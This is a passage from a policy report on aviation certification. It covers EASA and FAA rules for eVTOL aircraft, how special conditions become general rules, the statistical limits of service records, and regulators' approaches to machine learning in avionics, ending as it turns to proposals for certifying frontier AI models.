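At the strictest limit, an air taxi's death rate would therefore fall between a car's and a bus's. But the eVTOL figures count only random system failures, whereas the others include every cause of death. Tauszig notes that conventional aircraft are thought to be about ten times less safe when operational causes, such as pilot error, are counted as well as system failures. If the same were true of eVTOLs, the rate at the strictest limit would be about 8, or three times that of cars. EASA would have preferred a stricter target, but engineers find it difficult to analyse smaller probabilities. EASA relies on other requirements to limit the remaining risks.

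SC-VTOL also changes which failures a company has to plan for. Helicopter rules consider the loss of one engine, but an eVTOL may lose more performance if a battery fails. Tauszig gives the example of an aircraft with eight independent batteries, each of which fails about once in 10,000 hours. The chance that two particular batteries fail in the same hour is about one in 100 million, which is too high to ignore, and for three it is one in a trillion. The company must therefore show how far the aircraft can fly with two failed batteries, and the operator must plan routes that always keep a landing site within that range.

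SC-VTOL mostly states objectives and leaves the details to separate documents, called means of compliance. EASA itself wrote those that most affect design and published them in stages, while an industry working group had produced 16 technical standards by 2024. EASA's *Easy Access Rules for small category VCA* (2024) collects the requirements and EASA's methods in one free book. An outsider can therefore examine many of the methods that will count as proof of compliance, whereas the FAA settles the same points in issue papers.

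EASA had to revise its early text. The second version, *Special Condition for small-category VTOL-capable aircraft* (2024), raised the weight limit from 3,175 to 5,700 kg, partly to allow larger batteries. It also added a requirement for electrical wiring, because high-power systems bring new risks, and aligned some wording with the FAA's. The UK's aviation authority, the CAA, had inherited the first version and concluded from its own projects that the text needed revision.

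### The bill in Congress

The Aviation Innovation and Global Competitiveness Act, a bill that a US Senate committee approved in July 2026, would try to make certification more predictable where standards do not yet exist, according to Inman and colleagues. It would not create standards for eVTOLs. The bill would give the FAA 180 days to publish a plan that includes a stable policy on issue papers, special conditions and special class criteria.

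The FAA would also have to state how far companies can use industry standards as means of compliance, and which compliance findings are routine enough to delegate and which are critical to safety. The expected times would cover the applicant's replies as well as the FAA's work, but the FAA could exclude complex issues at its discretion. The hardest questions about a new kind of aircraft are likely to be complex, so the bill may give the least help to the applicants who wait longest. Three senators voted against the bill in committee. In early August 2026 it was awaiting a vote in the full Senate, and the House version had not left committee.

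### When to build a baseline

The number of special conditions a design needs is a poor guide to whether that approach will work. The FAA wrote 32 for magniX's electric engines but still kept the engines within its existing engine standards, because it could address the old rules one at a time. eVTOL aircraft were harder because they broke an assumption about what losing thrust means, and the rules on performance, control and emergency landings all relied on it. If an authority has to redefine terms that its other requirements use, it is already writing a new rulebook, and it is more likely to keep the rules consistent if it does so openly.

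A second reason to build a baseline is that other rules, including those for pilot qualification, depend on the aircraft's category. Joby could have met every special condition for its aircraft and still had nobody qualified to fly it commercially as a powered-lift aircraft. When several companies have similar designs, negotiating with each one separately is also wasteful, and potentially unfair if the results differ.

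It is harder to say when the authority should start writing standards. EASA wrote its baseline before it had certified any such aircraft and corrected it five years later. The FAA worked through several projects first, so its standards reflect more experience, but the first applicants bore the burden of that learning. EASA's approach seems better for applicants as long as the authority can revise the text easily, because even with an imperfect draft, they know what to design for. Much of the FAA's delay came from disagreement over the category rather than a deliberate choice to gather evidence.

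Both agencies could base the structure of their rules on those for small aeroplanes, compare an emergency landing with a glide, and use the failure rates already accepted for helicopters. An authority whose product is not similar to any existing one, as may be true of frontier AI, would first have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

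## How service experience turns special conditions into general rules

EASA and the FAA wrote common requirements for a new class of aircraft in SC-VTOL and the powered-lift circular. For a new feature on an otherwise ordinary aircraft, the authority usually repeats a requirement for one design after another and eventually adds it to the general airworthiness standards, where it applies to later applicants as an ordinary rule. This codification can take a few years or several decades, depending partly on how quickly the feature causes problems.

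### Nickel-cadmium batteries

Nickel-cadmium batteries caught fire in service long before lithium-ion batteries did. They deliver large currents, which makes them useful for starting turbine engines, and they became common in small aircraft. As a nickel-cadmium battery heats up, its voltage falls, so a charger that holds a constant voltage pushes more current through it, which heats it further. Battery fires and failures increased, and the FAA's battery rule for airliners was little more than a rewording of an older one and did not deal with the problem.

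The FAA amended the rule twice. From September 1977, a nickel-cadmium battery installation had to prevent hazardous effects from the maximum heat the battery could produce if it or any of its cells short-circuited. From March 1978, it also needed protection against overheating during charging. A manufacturer could control the charging rate automatically or fit a system that detected and warned of excessive temperature or battery failure, with a means of disconnecting the charger. The FAA applied these rules to airliners as well as small aircraft, although most of the fires that prompted them had been in small aircraft.

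In this case, fires in service led directly to a general rule. The rule suited the known mechanism well, because cutting off the charger breaks the cycle of heat and current. But it named only nickel-cadmium batteries, so it did not cover the Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries, and the FAA had to repeat both requirements as conditions 6 and 7 of the 787's special conditions. Disconnecting the charger does little for a lithium-ion cell with an internal short circuit, because the cell's own chemistry supplies the heat.

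### Fly-by-wire and the loads on the airframe

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, was the first airliner with a digital system of this kind. The computers can also reduce the loads on the airframe. In a gust, for example, they can move the ailerons to reduce how much the wing bends, which lets the manufacturer build a lighter wing. If that function fails, the next gust will bend the wing more.

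Part 25 had no adequate rule for this connection between electronics and structural strength, so the FAA covered it with special conditions on the "interaction of systems and structures". The FAA applied these conditions to airliners for more than 20 years, according to *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the rule that replaced them. The agency issued one set as late as 2022, when fly-by-wire was already common.

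Work on a general rule began in the early 1990s, when the FAA and the European authorities wanted to align their standards. The FAA gave the task to its Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee, which assigned it to separate working groups on engine installations, structural loads, system design and flight controls. The groups all considered failures that stay hidden until something else goes wrong, but their recommendations were inconsistent. In 2006 the FAA asked for another group to reconcile them, and that group finished in May 2010.

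EASA adopted the recommendations in stages. It put the system design group's changes into the first edition of CS-25 in October 2003. In December 2005 it added the loads group's text as CS 25.302, with the detailed criteria in an appendix. It adopted the reconciled criteria for hidden failures in January 2020. The FAA proposed its own version in December 2022 and adopted it in August 2024, about 30 years after announcing the loads group's task.

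### What section 25.302 requires

The FAA's section 25.302 applies to any system that can put loads on the airframe or change how the aircraft responds to gusts or the pilot's actions. These systems include flight controls, autopilots and fuel management systems. The rule covers only structure whose failure could prevent continued safe flight and landing.

The company first calculates the loads with the system working. The calculations must extend somewhat beyond the highest loads expected in service, in case the system behaves differently there, for example because a control surface has reached the end of its travel.

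The manufacturer then calculates the loads after a failure, and the strength it must provide depends on how likely the failure is. An airliner's structure normally has to withstand 1.5 times the highest load expected in service. For loads at the moment a system fails, this factor remains 1.5 if the failure happens at least once in 100,000 flight hours. For rarer failures, it falls on a logarithmic scale to 1.25 at once in a billion flight hours.

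For the rest of the flight, the factor depends on the probability of being in the failed state, which is the failure rate multiplied by the average time the failure lasts. The factor is again 1.5 at a probability of one in 100,000 but falls to 1.0 at one in a billion.

Suppose a system that reduces gust loads fails once in 10 million hours. At the moment of failure, the safety factor is 1.375. If the failure lasts an hour on average, the probability of being in the failed state is one in 10 million, and the factor for the rest of the flight is 1.25. If nobody notices the failure for 100 hours, the probability rises to one in 100,000, and the factor returns to 1.5. A company can therefore use a lighter structure if its systems detect failures quickly.

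The rule also requires the aircraft to warn the crew of certain failures before take-off, as far as practicable. The FAA takes this to mean that the aircraft must detect such failures automatically if current technology allows it. Further requirements cover flights that depart with a known failure.

### From the special conditions to the rule

The FAA initially planned to change the special conditions' criteria when it codified them. Its 2022 proposal was simpler and in some cases stricter. Boeing, Airbus and other manufacturers did not object to codification, but they asked the FAA to use EASA's wording. EASA and the Canadian and Brazilian authorities made the same request. With different criteria, manufacturers would have had to do two sets of calculations for the same aircraft.

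The FAA agreed. It noted that the special conditions used the same safety factors as EASA's rule and had "proven to provide a satisfactory level of safety", so stricter criteria were unnecessary. Here codification worked as its supporters describe, with years of use showing which text to adopt. The decision also shows how much commenters can influence a general rule, whereas the FAA had dismissed many comments on magniX's special conditions because those conditions applied to only one company.

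The final rule still differs from EASA's in two significant ways. One is that EASA's version adds requirements on flutter, a vibration that can build up until it destroys the structure, while the FAA considered its existing flutter rule sufficient.

The other difference concerns single failures. The special conditions covered any failure "not shown to be extremely improbable", as EASA's rule still does. Airbus, Bombardier and the Canadian authority wanted the same limit in the American rule, so that a company could exclude a single failure by showing that it was rare enough. Boeing sided with the FAA, which required companies to consider all single failures, whatever their calculated probability. The FAA had long read its special conditions this way, and its 1988 guidance took the same general position, but the new rule stated the requirement explicitly.

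### Hazards that are not novel

Section 25.302 is part of a larger rule on safety assessments, which also addresses some hazards that special conditions could not have. For example, a backup system can fail without anyone noticing, so that the next failure is catastrophic. The FAA can write special conditions only for novel features, but hidden failures can also happen in conventional aircraft. Until 2024, its regulations did not prevent it from certifying an aircraft with this weakness. Manufacturers scheduled inspections for hidden failures, but only as industry practice.

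The FAA now requires companies to limit the likelihood that two failures together cause a catastrophe when either could stay hidden for more than one flight. Companies must also include the necessary inspections in the aircraft's mandatory maintenance tasks.

The rule also responds to several NTSB recommendations. Two date from 1999, after the NTSB investigated the crash of a Boeing 737 whose rudder had moved the wrong way. They called for reliable backup in rudder systems and for aircraft that could land safely after a flight control jammed. Another, from 2014, came from the 787 battery investigation and concerned unjustified assumptions in safety assessments. The FAA addressed it in the guidance accompanying the rule.

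### The June 2026 proposal

The FAA's proposal of 26 June 2026, "Transport Airplane and Propulsion Certification Modernization", would codify a collection of smaller requirements. The FAA calls it "deregulatory and relieving" because manufacturers would need fewer exemptions, special conditions and equivalent level of safety findings. The agency expects certification to become cheaper and faster with no loss of safety.

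Many of the changes concern cabins. *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates*, AVweb's report on the proposal, lists emergency exit signs and lighting, fire protection in lavatories, medical stretchers and oxygen outlets. The FAA would also require propeller airliners to have a means of preventing pilots from moving the power levers below flight idle in the air, unless the aircraft is certified for that use. A related provision covers jets with thrust reversers meant for use on the ground.

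For private aircraft, the 2026 proposal would complete a process that began with exemptions. Part 25 was written for rows of airline seats, a layout that suits few business jets. The FAA's *Special Requirements for Private Use Transport Category Airplanes* (2009) offered owners an alternative set of cabin rules. These could require more fire extinguishers, safer cooktops and possibly a flight attendant, but would make certification quicker and cheaper. The 2026 proposal would remove this separate regulation, move parts of it into Part 25, and define "low-occupancy" and "non-commercially operated" aircraft.

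The draft guidance, a revision of the FAA's *Transport Airplane Cabin Interiors Crashworthiness Handbook*, describes a new section on showers, large display screens and large glass panels. The FAA set a special condition for large glass panels in the cabin of Dassault's Falcon 7X business jet in 2019. In the draft, the FAA accepts EASA's published methods of showing compliance for most of the new cabin rules. One small difference is that a glass panel would pass the FAA's strength test only if no particles flew off it.

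The FAA's summary of the proposal does not estimate the savings. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association's *ARAC Business Cabin Interiors Recommendation* argued for codifying the cabin requirements and cited the FAA's 2007 forecast that the separate rules for private aircraft could save about $725,000 per aircraft. That forecast was for an earlier regulation, so it is only a rough guide to what the new proposal might save.

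Large manufacturers could benefit too, including Boeing, Airbus, Embraer and Bombardier (Shepardson, 2026, *FAA proposes to speed new commercial aircraft certifications*). The head of the International Federation of Airworthiness welcomed the effort to harmonise standards in the federation's *FAA Transport Airplane and Propulsion Certification Modernization NPRM*. The National Air Transportation Association, a trade group, took no position in its *FAA Proposes Updates to Transport Airplane Certification Standards* (2026) but suggested that members who modify or charter aircraft review the proposal.

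The FAA (2026) extended the comment period on request, moving the closing date from 25 August to 24 September. It listed no final rule in mid-September. The 2024 rule took 20 months to go from proposal to final text, so this one may not be ready before 2028.

### When to codify

With a general rule, a company knows the requirements before it designs the aircraft, and the authority doesn't have to prepare the same text repeatedly. All manufacturers can comment on a requirement that will apply to them. Competitors also face the same wording, whereas with special conditions the text written for the first applicant may influence the text for everyone else.

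The case for turning special conditions into a general rule is strongest when their wording has stopped changing. The FAA's *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024) proposed replacing the agency's cybersecurity special conditions with general rules for airliners, engines and propellers, at the same level of safety. Yet in June 2026, almost two years later, the FAA issued the same conditions for a modified Boeing 757.

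The main reason to wait is that early experience may show the requirement is wrong. An authority can correct a special condition for the next applicant, but amending a general rule takes much longer, and mistakes or outdated terms can remain in it for decades. Two sections of Part 25 still use "extremely remote" to mean what the FAA now calls "extremely improbable". The failure rates permitted by the two terms now differ by a factor of about a hundred. In 2024 the FAA explained the old meaning but did not change the wording.

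Lithium-ion batteries, still subject to special conditions in 2026, are a reasonable argument for waiting to write a general rule. A rule written in 2007 would probably have resembled the 787's special conditions, which did not specify a test for thermal runaway in a single cell. The authority could still put the safety objective in a general rule and leave the test to guidance, which is easier to revise.

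Waiting to write a general rule is useful only if someone is learning from service experience. The FAA received the reconciled recommendations on hidden failures in 2010 but did not propose a rule until 2022. Between those years, special conditions protected passengers on aircraft with novel flight controls but did not address hidden failures in conventional systems.

### How much a safe record can prove

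The FAA relied on years of satisfactory service when it wrote the special conditions for fly-by-wire into its general rules. Such a record is good evidence that a failure is not common, but weak evidence that it happens no more than once in a billion hours.

If a failure happens at a constant average rate λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below λ, engineers need enough failure-free hours to make that probability no more than 5%. This takes about 3/λ hours. For a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year, the results are:

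| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours needed | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 hours (10⁻⁵) | 300,000 | About 5 weeks |
| 1 in 10 million hours (10⁻⁷) | 30 million | 10 years |
| 1 in a billion hours (10⁻⁹) | 3 billion | 1,000 years |

A single failure during that time would raise the hours required in the last row to about 4.7 billion. There is much less evidence before certification. A flight-test programme of 5,000 hours without a particular failure shows, at the same confidence level, only that the failure happens less often than about once every 1,700 hours.

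The middle row is more encouraging because a large fleet can test its rate within a decade. That rate, one accident per 10 million hours, was the original target for all catastrophic system failures together. Service experience can therefore confirm that a type is safe overall, but only after the aircraft has carried passengers for years, and it still cannot confirm the rate assigned to each separate failure.

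Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA applied the same reasoning to software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Software fails when an input exposes a design mistake, not because it wears out. Since those inputs arrive unpredictably, testers can treat the failures as random and estimate their rate. But showing that the rate is low enough for a critical aircraft system would again take far too long.

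Butler and Finelli also examined two possible shortcuts. One is to extrapolate from the rate at which testers find and correct mistakes, but this would also take an impractical amount of testing when failures are so rare. The other is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions outvote a faulty one. The calculated reliability is very high if the versions fail independently, but different programmers can make the same mistake, and testing for rare shared failures would take as long as testing the software directly.

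Authorities judge software largely by how the company developed it. *Safety Expertise and the Perils of Novelty*, by McCormick, Graydon and colleagues, describes the accepted standard, DO-178C, which includes objectives for how thoroughly tests cover the requirements and the code. The standard addresses whether software does what its requirements specify, so a separate safety process has to establish whether those requirements are safe.

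### Downer's argument

In *Rational Accidents* (2024), the sociologist John Downer tries to explain how airliners became so reliable despite these limits. He accepts that they are extremely safe but argues that tests and models could not have shown this in advance.

One of Downer's examples is the test in which engineers fire dead birds into a running jet engine. They must choose the number, size and speed of the birds, and decide whether the result represents an encounter with a live flock. More testing can answer some of these questions, but each new test requires further judgements about what is relevant. Models also depend on judgement, for instance when engineers assume that two failures are independent. Some judgements will be wrong even if everyone does competent work, and Downer calls the resulting disasters "rational accidents".

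Downer attributes aviation's success mainly to slow change. A new airliner usually resembles earlier ones, so their millions of flight hours also provide evidence about the new one. Investigators study accidents closely, and manufacturers correct the faults that investigators find while leaving most of the design alone. Over many years, this has removed hazards that nobody predicted. He also thinks manufacturers have strong reasons to be cautious, because a reputation for crashes can ruin an airliner commercially.

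Concorde is one of his counterexamples. Its design departed much further from earlier aircraft than most airliners' designs do, and its small fleet flew relatively little. It had no fatal accident in its first 24 years of commercial service. In July 2000, a tyre burst on take-off from Paris, debris struck the wing, and a fuel tank ruptured. The crash killed 113 people. That one accident moved Concorde from one of the safest airliners to one of the worst, measured by fatal accidents per flight, because it had made too few flights for its earlier record to show that it was safe.

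If Downer is right, whether special conditions succeed depends heavily on the rest of the aircraft being familiar. The A380 had an unusual double-deck cabin, but most of its engineering came from a long line of earlier airliners. Its safety record is then only limited evidence that an authority can assess something with no such history.

### Replies to Downer

Tests are much better at finding hazards than at proving that hazards are rare. The NTSB and its Japanese counterpart made thermal runaway spread through a 787 battery in only a handful of tests. Boeing could have learned this before certification, without waiting for fires in service. Passing a test does not prove a one-in-a-billion failure rate, as Downer argues, but the test is still important.

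The statistical limit also applies most directly to a system that engineers know only from its overall behaviour. They usually know more, and may have failure rates for the same components in other products, measurements of the materials, and a physical explanation of how each part breaks. They can use failure rates that are measurable in a reasonable time to calculate how rarely separate channels would fail together.

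This reply depends on the channels being independent. McCormick and colleagues give examples in which supposedly separate systems failed together. In one aircraft, debris from an engine disabled all the parallel hydraulic systems. In another, a galley sink overflowed onto four generator control units installed close together. Engineers learned to look for such shared causes largely from earlier accidents, which supports Downer's account of where the knowledge came from.

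Aviation has also adopted some large innovations successfully, including fly-by-wire controls and composite airframes. Downer's supporters can answer that both arrived gradually. Military aircraft used fly-by-wire before the A320, and Airbus and Boeing built composite tails long before the 787's composite fuselage. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a small step, and people can easily call a step small after it has succeeded.

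Small design changes can also be dangerous. MCAS was a modest addition to an aircraft family with decades of service, and the family's familiarity made the addition easier to overlook. A long service record is evidence about a new model only if the change has not undermined the conditions that made the earlier models safe, and finding that out requires analysing the change.

McCormick, a retired certification specialist, and his NASA co-authors take a position between Downer's and a purely procedural view. They agree that aviation safety owes much to lessons from experience, but emphasise the experts who apply those lessons. They think following the safety standards is not enough, because engineers also need the judgement to recognise which old assumptions a new design breaks. When a design is very new, perhaps nobody has that judgement yet.

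They recommend introducing such systems gradually, starting where failures would do little harm. An unmanned crop-spraying aircraft, for example, can fly over a field that its operator keeps clear of people. Aircraft supervised from the ground might carry cargo before they carry passengers. Operators would have to monitor these flights closely and share what they learned, including with competitors. This approach provides service experience while putting fewer lives at risk, but the experience may transfer poorly to other uses, because operators learn little about emergency landings in a city from thousands of safe hours over an empty field.

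## How aviation authorities approach machine learning on board aircraft

Aircraft makers want machine learning mostly for tasks that programmers cannot easily write rules for. A program that finds a runway in a camera image would need rules for snow, glare, worn paint and wet tarmac at dusk. It is easier to train a neural network on many labelled pictures of runways. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) gives perception in poor visibility and flight path prediction as examples of such tasks. The FAA and EASA both plan to admit these functions gradually, starting where a failure would do little harm, much as McCormick and colleagues recommend for very new aircraft.

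### Why DO-178C does not fit a neural network

Under DO-178C, the accepted standard for aircraft software, engineers derive software requirements from the system's requirements, then write code to meet them. They record which requirement each piece of code implements and which tests check each requirement. A reviewer can then check that the software meets every requirement and contains no code that lacks one. The amount of evidence required depends on the software's assurance level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety.

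A neural network multiplies the numbers in an image by a large set of other numbers, called weights, adds up the results and repeats the process many times. Training adjusts the weights until the network's answers match the labels on its examples. Nobody writes a requirement for an individual weight. According to the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, signed in July 2024, this breaks the links engineers rely on, because they can neither derive the weights from the system's requirements nor trace the weights back to those requirements to show that they are met.

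Measuring how much of the code the tests cover doesn't help much either. The code that runs a network is mainly a few loops of arithmetic, and processing a single image may run nearly all of it. A developer could test every line without learning whether the network mistakes a motorway for a runway. In failure analysis, engineers normally list the ways each part can fail and work out the consequences, but the FAA warns that they may be unable to identify a learned function's abnormal behaviour in advance.

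DO-178C still covers part of the work of certifying a machine learning system. The FAA treats a trained network as a mathematical function, and the software and hardware that run it as conventional engineering. Conventional methods can show that the aircraft's computer runs the network faithfully, but not that the network's outputs are good enough.

### The FAA's roadmap

The FAA distinguishes between "learned" and "learning" AI. A learned system stops changing before certification. The manufacturer can use data collected in service to train a better version, but must show that each new version is safe before installing it. A learning system continues to change while the aircraft is in use, so nobody can test every version. The FAA would have to approve the learning process, and the system might still learn something wrong and become less safe than it was at certification.

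A type certificate approves a fixed design, so it is especially poorly suited to a system that keeps learning in use. The FAA thinks such systems may need new regulations, perhaps with continuous monitoring or repeated certification. It has made them a lower priority, and in 2024 it expected research on them to stay at an early stage for more than three years.

An aircraft's surroundings can still change after its network is frozen. For example, an airport may install lights unlike any in the training images. The FAA would handle such changes through the monitoring that already applies to aircraft in service.

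The FAA expects its existing rules to be adequate for learned systems. Those rules require equipment to perform its intended function without creating an unacceptable hazard, and they worked when software was first introduced in aircraft. The agency lacks an accepted way to prove that a learned function complies, so an issue paper on the means of compliance should be enough, without a special condition. But in its roadmap, the FAA also expects special conditions to record the criteria from early projects for later applicants to use. The agency seems not to have settled whether it will rely on issue papers or special conditions, and the answer may differ by function.

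The agency is also working with NASA on a more general way to argue that a system is safe. A developer would have to establish three properties:

- intent, meaning that the developer has correctly defined what the system should do;
- correctness, meaning that the system does it;
- innocuity, meaning that anything else the system does causes no unacceptable harm.

The FAA considers innocuity the largest challenge for AI. A reviewer can check conventional software for code that has no matching requirement, but cannot pick out the equivalent parts of a neural network.

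Another of the roadmap's principles is to avoid describing AI as a person, so AI can perform autopilot functions but cannot be a "copilot". The concern is partly legal, because the designer must remain responsible for what the system does. The FAA also worries that pilots who think of a system as a colleague will expect it to fail in the ways a person would.

The FAA planned to draft a policy by the end of 2024 that would tell applicants to disclose any use of AI early. Because these projects are novel, FAA staff would be directly involved in them, which should reduce the risk of the agency missing a new function because of delegation, as happened with MCAS. The FAA also expected to publish position papers on particular uses in early 2026. Its *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page listed no drafts on 28 September 2026, but a draft policy may have already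 closed for comment.

### EASA's levels and its 2025 proposal

EASA classifies AI by how it shares work with people. EASA (2026) described four levels in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities:

| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information automatically, with no link to decisions |
| 1 | Helps a person take in information or make a decision |
| 2 | Makes decisions or acts automatically under human oversight |
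| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time |

One Level 1 use is a cockpit program from Kairós Aeroespacial that organises information and compares options for the crew. Kairós stresses that the pilot still decides (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*).

The level does not show how dangerous a failure would be. A Level 1 system that gives a pilot the wrong position on a foggy approach could do more harm than a Level 2 system that adjusts the cabin temperature. EASA therefore also considers the safety risk and how far people rely on the system's output. For example, a company may not have to qualify an AI-based engineering tool if someone independently checks all its output.

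EASA has developed its method in a series of concept papers, which are non-binding guidance. The first covered Level 1, and the second, in March 2024, added Level 2. A proposed third, released in June (EASA, 2026), extends to Level 3 and also covers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit facts and rules. In a 2021 draft, EASA accepted that it "may not always be able to open the 'AI black box'" far enough, in which case applicants would have to reduce the risk in some other way.

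EASA's first proposal for AI rules, NPA 2025-07, followed in November 2025. It sets out general specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation at Levels 1 and 2, covering assurance, human factors and ethics. EASA wrote them to match the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes the proposal as the first step of a longer rulemaking task. Comments closed in March 2026. According to Ryan, as of September EASA had not published its responses and still had to adapt the general text to particular areas of aviation in a second proposal.

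The two agencies are approaching machine learning as they approached eVTOL aircraft. EASA is writing a common text before it has much experience with products, while the FAA is working through individual projects and plans to generalise later. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes EASA's requirements as independent of any one technology. That should help the requirements last, but much of the detail applicants need will have to come from industry standards.

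### The joint industry standard

SAE International and EUROCAE, which publish technical standards for aviation, formed a joint committee on AI in 2019 with members from industry, the authorities and universities. The committee is writing a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for learned functions, which DO-178C does not fully cover.

The draft applies to a "machine learning constituent", which consists of one or more trained models and the data processing needed to run them. Engineers treat this package as a single unit and use existing standards for the rest of the aircraft. Since any trained model makes some mistakes, they must decide in advance what error rate is acceptable. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, set narrow limits for the first edition. It covers only models that stop learning before use and that developers trained on examples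 with known answers. It also excludes the two highest assurance levels:

| Assurance level | Worst effect of a failure | Covered by the first edition? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | No |
| B | Hazardous | No |
| C | Major | Yes |
| D | Minor | Yes |

The table omits level E because a function with no effect on safety needs little or no assurance. The same function can have different levels in different aircraft. The FAA suggests that level D may be enough for a system that could cause a small uncrewed aircraft to lose control. A neural network might therefore fly a small drone years before it could do anything comparable in an airliner.

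SAE's first ballot on the standard ended in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. The committee then aimed to publish in June 2026, but in late October 2026 EUROCAE's WG-114 page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. Separate reports on human factors and information security had the same target date, and one on reinforcement learning was due in mid-2027.

### Assuring a network that finds runways

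The Swiss company Daedalean has worked with both EASA and the FAA on neural networks for landing guidance and for spotting other aircraft. Its first joint study with EASA produced a "W-shaped" process for assuring a learned function. Conventional development follows a V, with requirements down one side and matching tests up the other. The W adds a second V, so that engineers verify the network after training and again after they convert it to run on the aircraft's computer. A second, ten-month study developed the method further, according to Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project*. In 2022, the FAA published a report on its joint research with Daedalean into runway guidance for automatic landing in light aircraft.

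For a camera system that finds a runway and works out the aircraft's position relative to it, the process looks roughly like this.

The developer defines the operating conditions in which the network may be used, including runway types, distances, approach angles, light and weather. If these cover only paved runways in daylight, the developer doesn't have to prove that the network works at night, but the aircraft then needs a way to stop pilots from relying on it after dark.

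The training and test images have to represent all of those conditions, including rare combinations such as low sun on a wet runway. EASA expects applicants to explain how they selected, labelled and protected the data. They must also keep the test images separate from the training images. A camera takes many nearly identical pictures during one approach, so if some are used for training and others for testing, the network will appear better than it is.

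A network generalises if it performs about as well on new images as on those it was trained on. The calculation used for failure-free flight hours also applies here. If the network makes no errors in *n* independent test approaches, engineers can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 3/*n*. At that confidence level, 10,000 error-free approaches would show an error rate below about one in 3,300, and showing a rate below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000. Photographs from the same approach don't count as independent tests, and the result holds only if the test approaches resemble those that pilots will fly. Developers also test robustness, for example by adding blur or dirt to the images.

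Runtime monitoring uses a conventional program to check the network's outputs during flight. The program might reject a detected runway if its shape is impossible, or if its position jumps sideways between images or conflicts with satellite navigation. Suppose the network misplaces the runway once in 1,000 approaches and the monitor misses one error in 100. If these failures are independent, an undetected error happens once in 100,000 approaches. But if the monitor uses the same camera, glare could cause both to fail. If the monitor missed half of the errors, the rate would be one in 2,000.

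When the monitor rejects the machine learning model's answer, the pilot can take over, or a simpler conventional system can make the aircraft climb away. The FAA asks why a backup that can guarantee safe performance should not be the main system. One answer is that the backup may be safe but unable to do the main system's job. For example, climbing away avoids a bad landing, but the aircraft still has to land.

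With a good monitor and backup, the network can be much less reliable than the landing system as a whole must be. The approach therefore suits landing guidance better than tasks where the answer can't be easily checked or the attempt can't be safely abandoned.

### What the authorities have approved

The FAA acknowledged in its roadmap that it was using issue papers with companies that wanted AI in their avionics. According to Daedalean's own timeline, the FAA had written an issue paper and EASA a CRI for neural networks, but a specific application had yet to be certified. Both authorities generally keep such documents confidential, so outsiders cannot compare the evidence each one demanded.

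Neither the FAA's 2024 roadmap nor EASA's September 2026 paper identifies a special condition for an on-board machine-learning function, and it is unclear whether either authority has written one. Their public statements describe guidance and early projects but give no example of a certified neural network in a critical role.

In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected the first European AI approvals to be for systems that warn pilots they may run off the end of the runway, followed by traffic detection. EASA certified a runway overrun warning system for Embraer's E2 jets in July 2026, but Asian Aviation's *Embraer E2 jets win EASA certification for ROAAS safety tech* (2026) calls it "energy-based" and does not mention machine learning, so the certification is not good evidence of an AI approval.

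Collision avoidance may be the closest thing to an accepted use. The FAA says ACAS X, the latest standard for systems that warn pilots of nearby aircraft, uses risk models developed through machine learning. The learning helped engineers design the standard's logic but does not continue in the aircraft, which makes ACAS X a much easier case than a network that interprets camera images.

### What remains out of reach

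Several kinds of AI have no agreed route to approval, though no authority has announced a permanent ban on any kind. Systems that keep learning in service are the clearest example, because the version in the air may differ from the one engineers tested.

The first industry standard also does not cover functions whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic, even if the network is frozen. In 2024 the FAA thought common methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years, with enough research. A US government research report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), still described uncertainty about how to certify AI with confidence. Starting with less critical functions should teach engineers how networks fail in practice, but it will not supply the statistics missing for the most critical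 ones, because a catastrophic failure must be about 10,000 times rarer than a major one.

Reinforcement learning is difficult for a different reason. A system that learns by trial and reward may find a strategy that nobody labelled as right or wrong, so engineers may not be able to count its errors as they can for a network tested on labelled images of runways. Its training also depends on how realistic the simulator was. The industry committee has left reinforcement learning for a later edition.

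Large language models are even harder to fit into the process. They accept almost any text and can produce almost any reply, so a developer would struggle to define their operating conditions or collect representative tests. The FAA is mainly interested in them as tools on the ground, where they might help engineers trace requirements or find gaps in safety reports. Even there, it warns that they can produce fabricated material, and it holds companies responsible for whatever they submit.

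EASA has begun to explore Level 3 systems, in which the human operator may be far away or absent. Most of its earlier guidance could rely on a person to notice a bad answer and take over. Without that person, the monitor and the backup have to handle every failure, so they may need the high assurance levels that the network could not reach.

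## Proposals and laws that would set requirements for a single AI model

Aviation authorities have no agreed way to approve a large language model for use on board an aircraft. Some AI policy researchers want to apply aviation's methods to certifying the most capable models themselves, wherever people use them. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes the problem such a system would address. Dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly and go unnoticed, and a developer may be unable to prevent misuse after release. The paper proposes that governments set safety standards, get information about the development process, and enforce compliance, possibly through licences.

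The idea had some support in the industry. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate in 2023 that his company supported licensing requirements like those in other high-risk fields. *Certified Safe*, published in August 2024, turned the idea into a detailed procedure based mainly on FAA type certification. A hypothetical Federal AI Administration would take each model through five phases:

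| Phase | Main work | What the developer needs to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Ideation | The developer discusses its plans with the regulator | A report of planned computing power |
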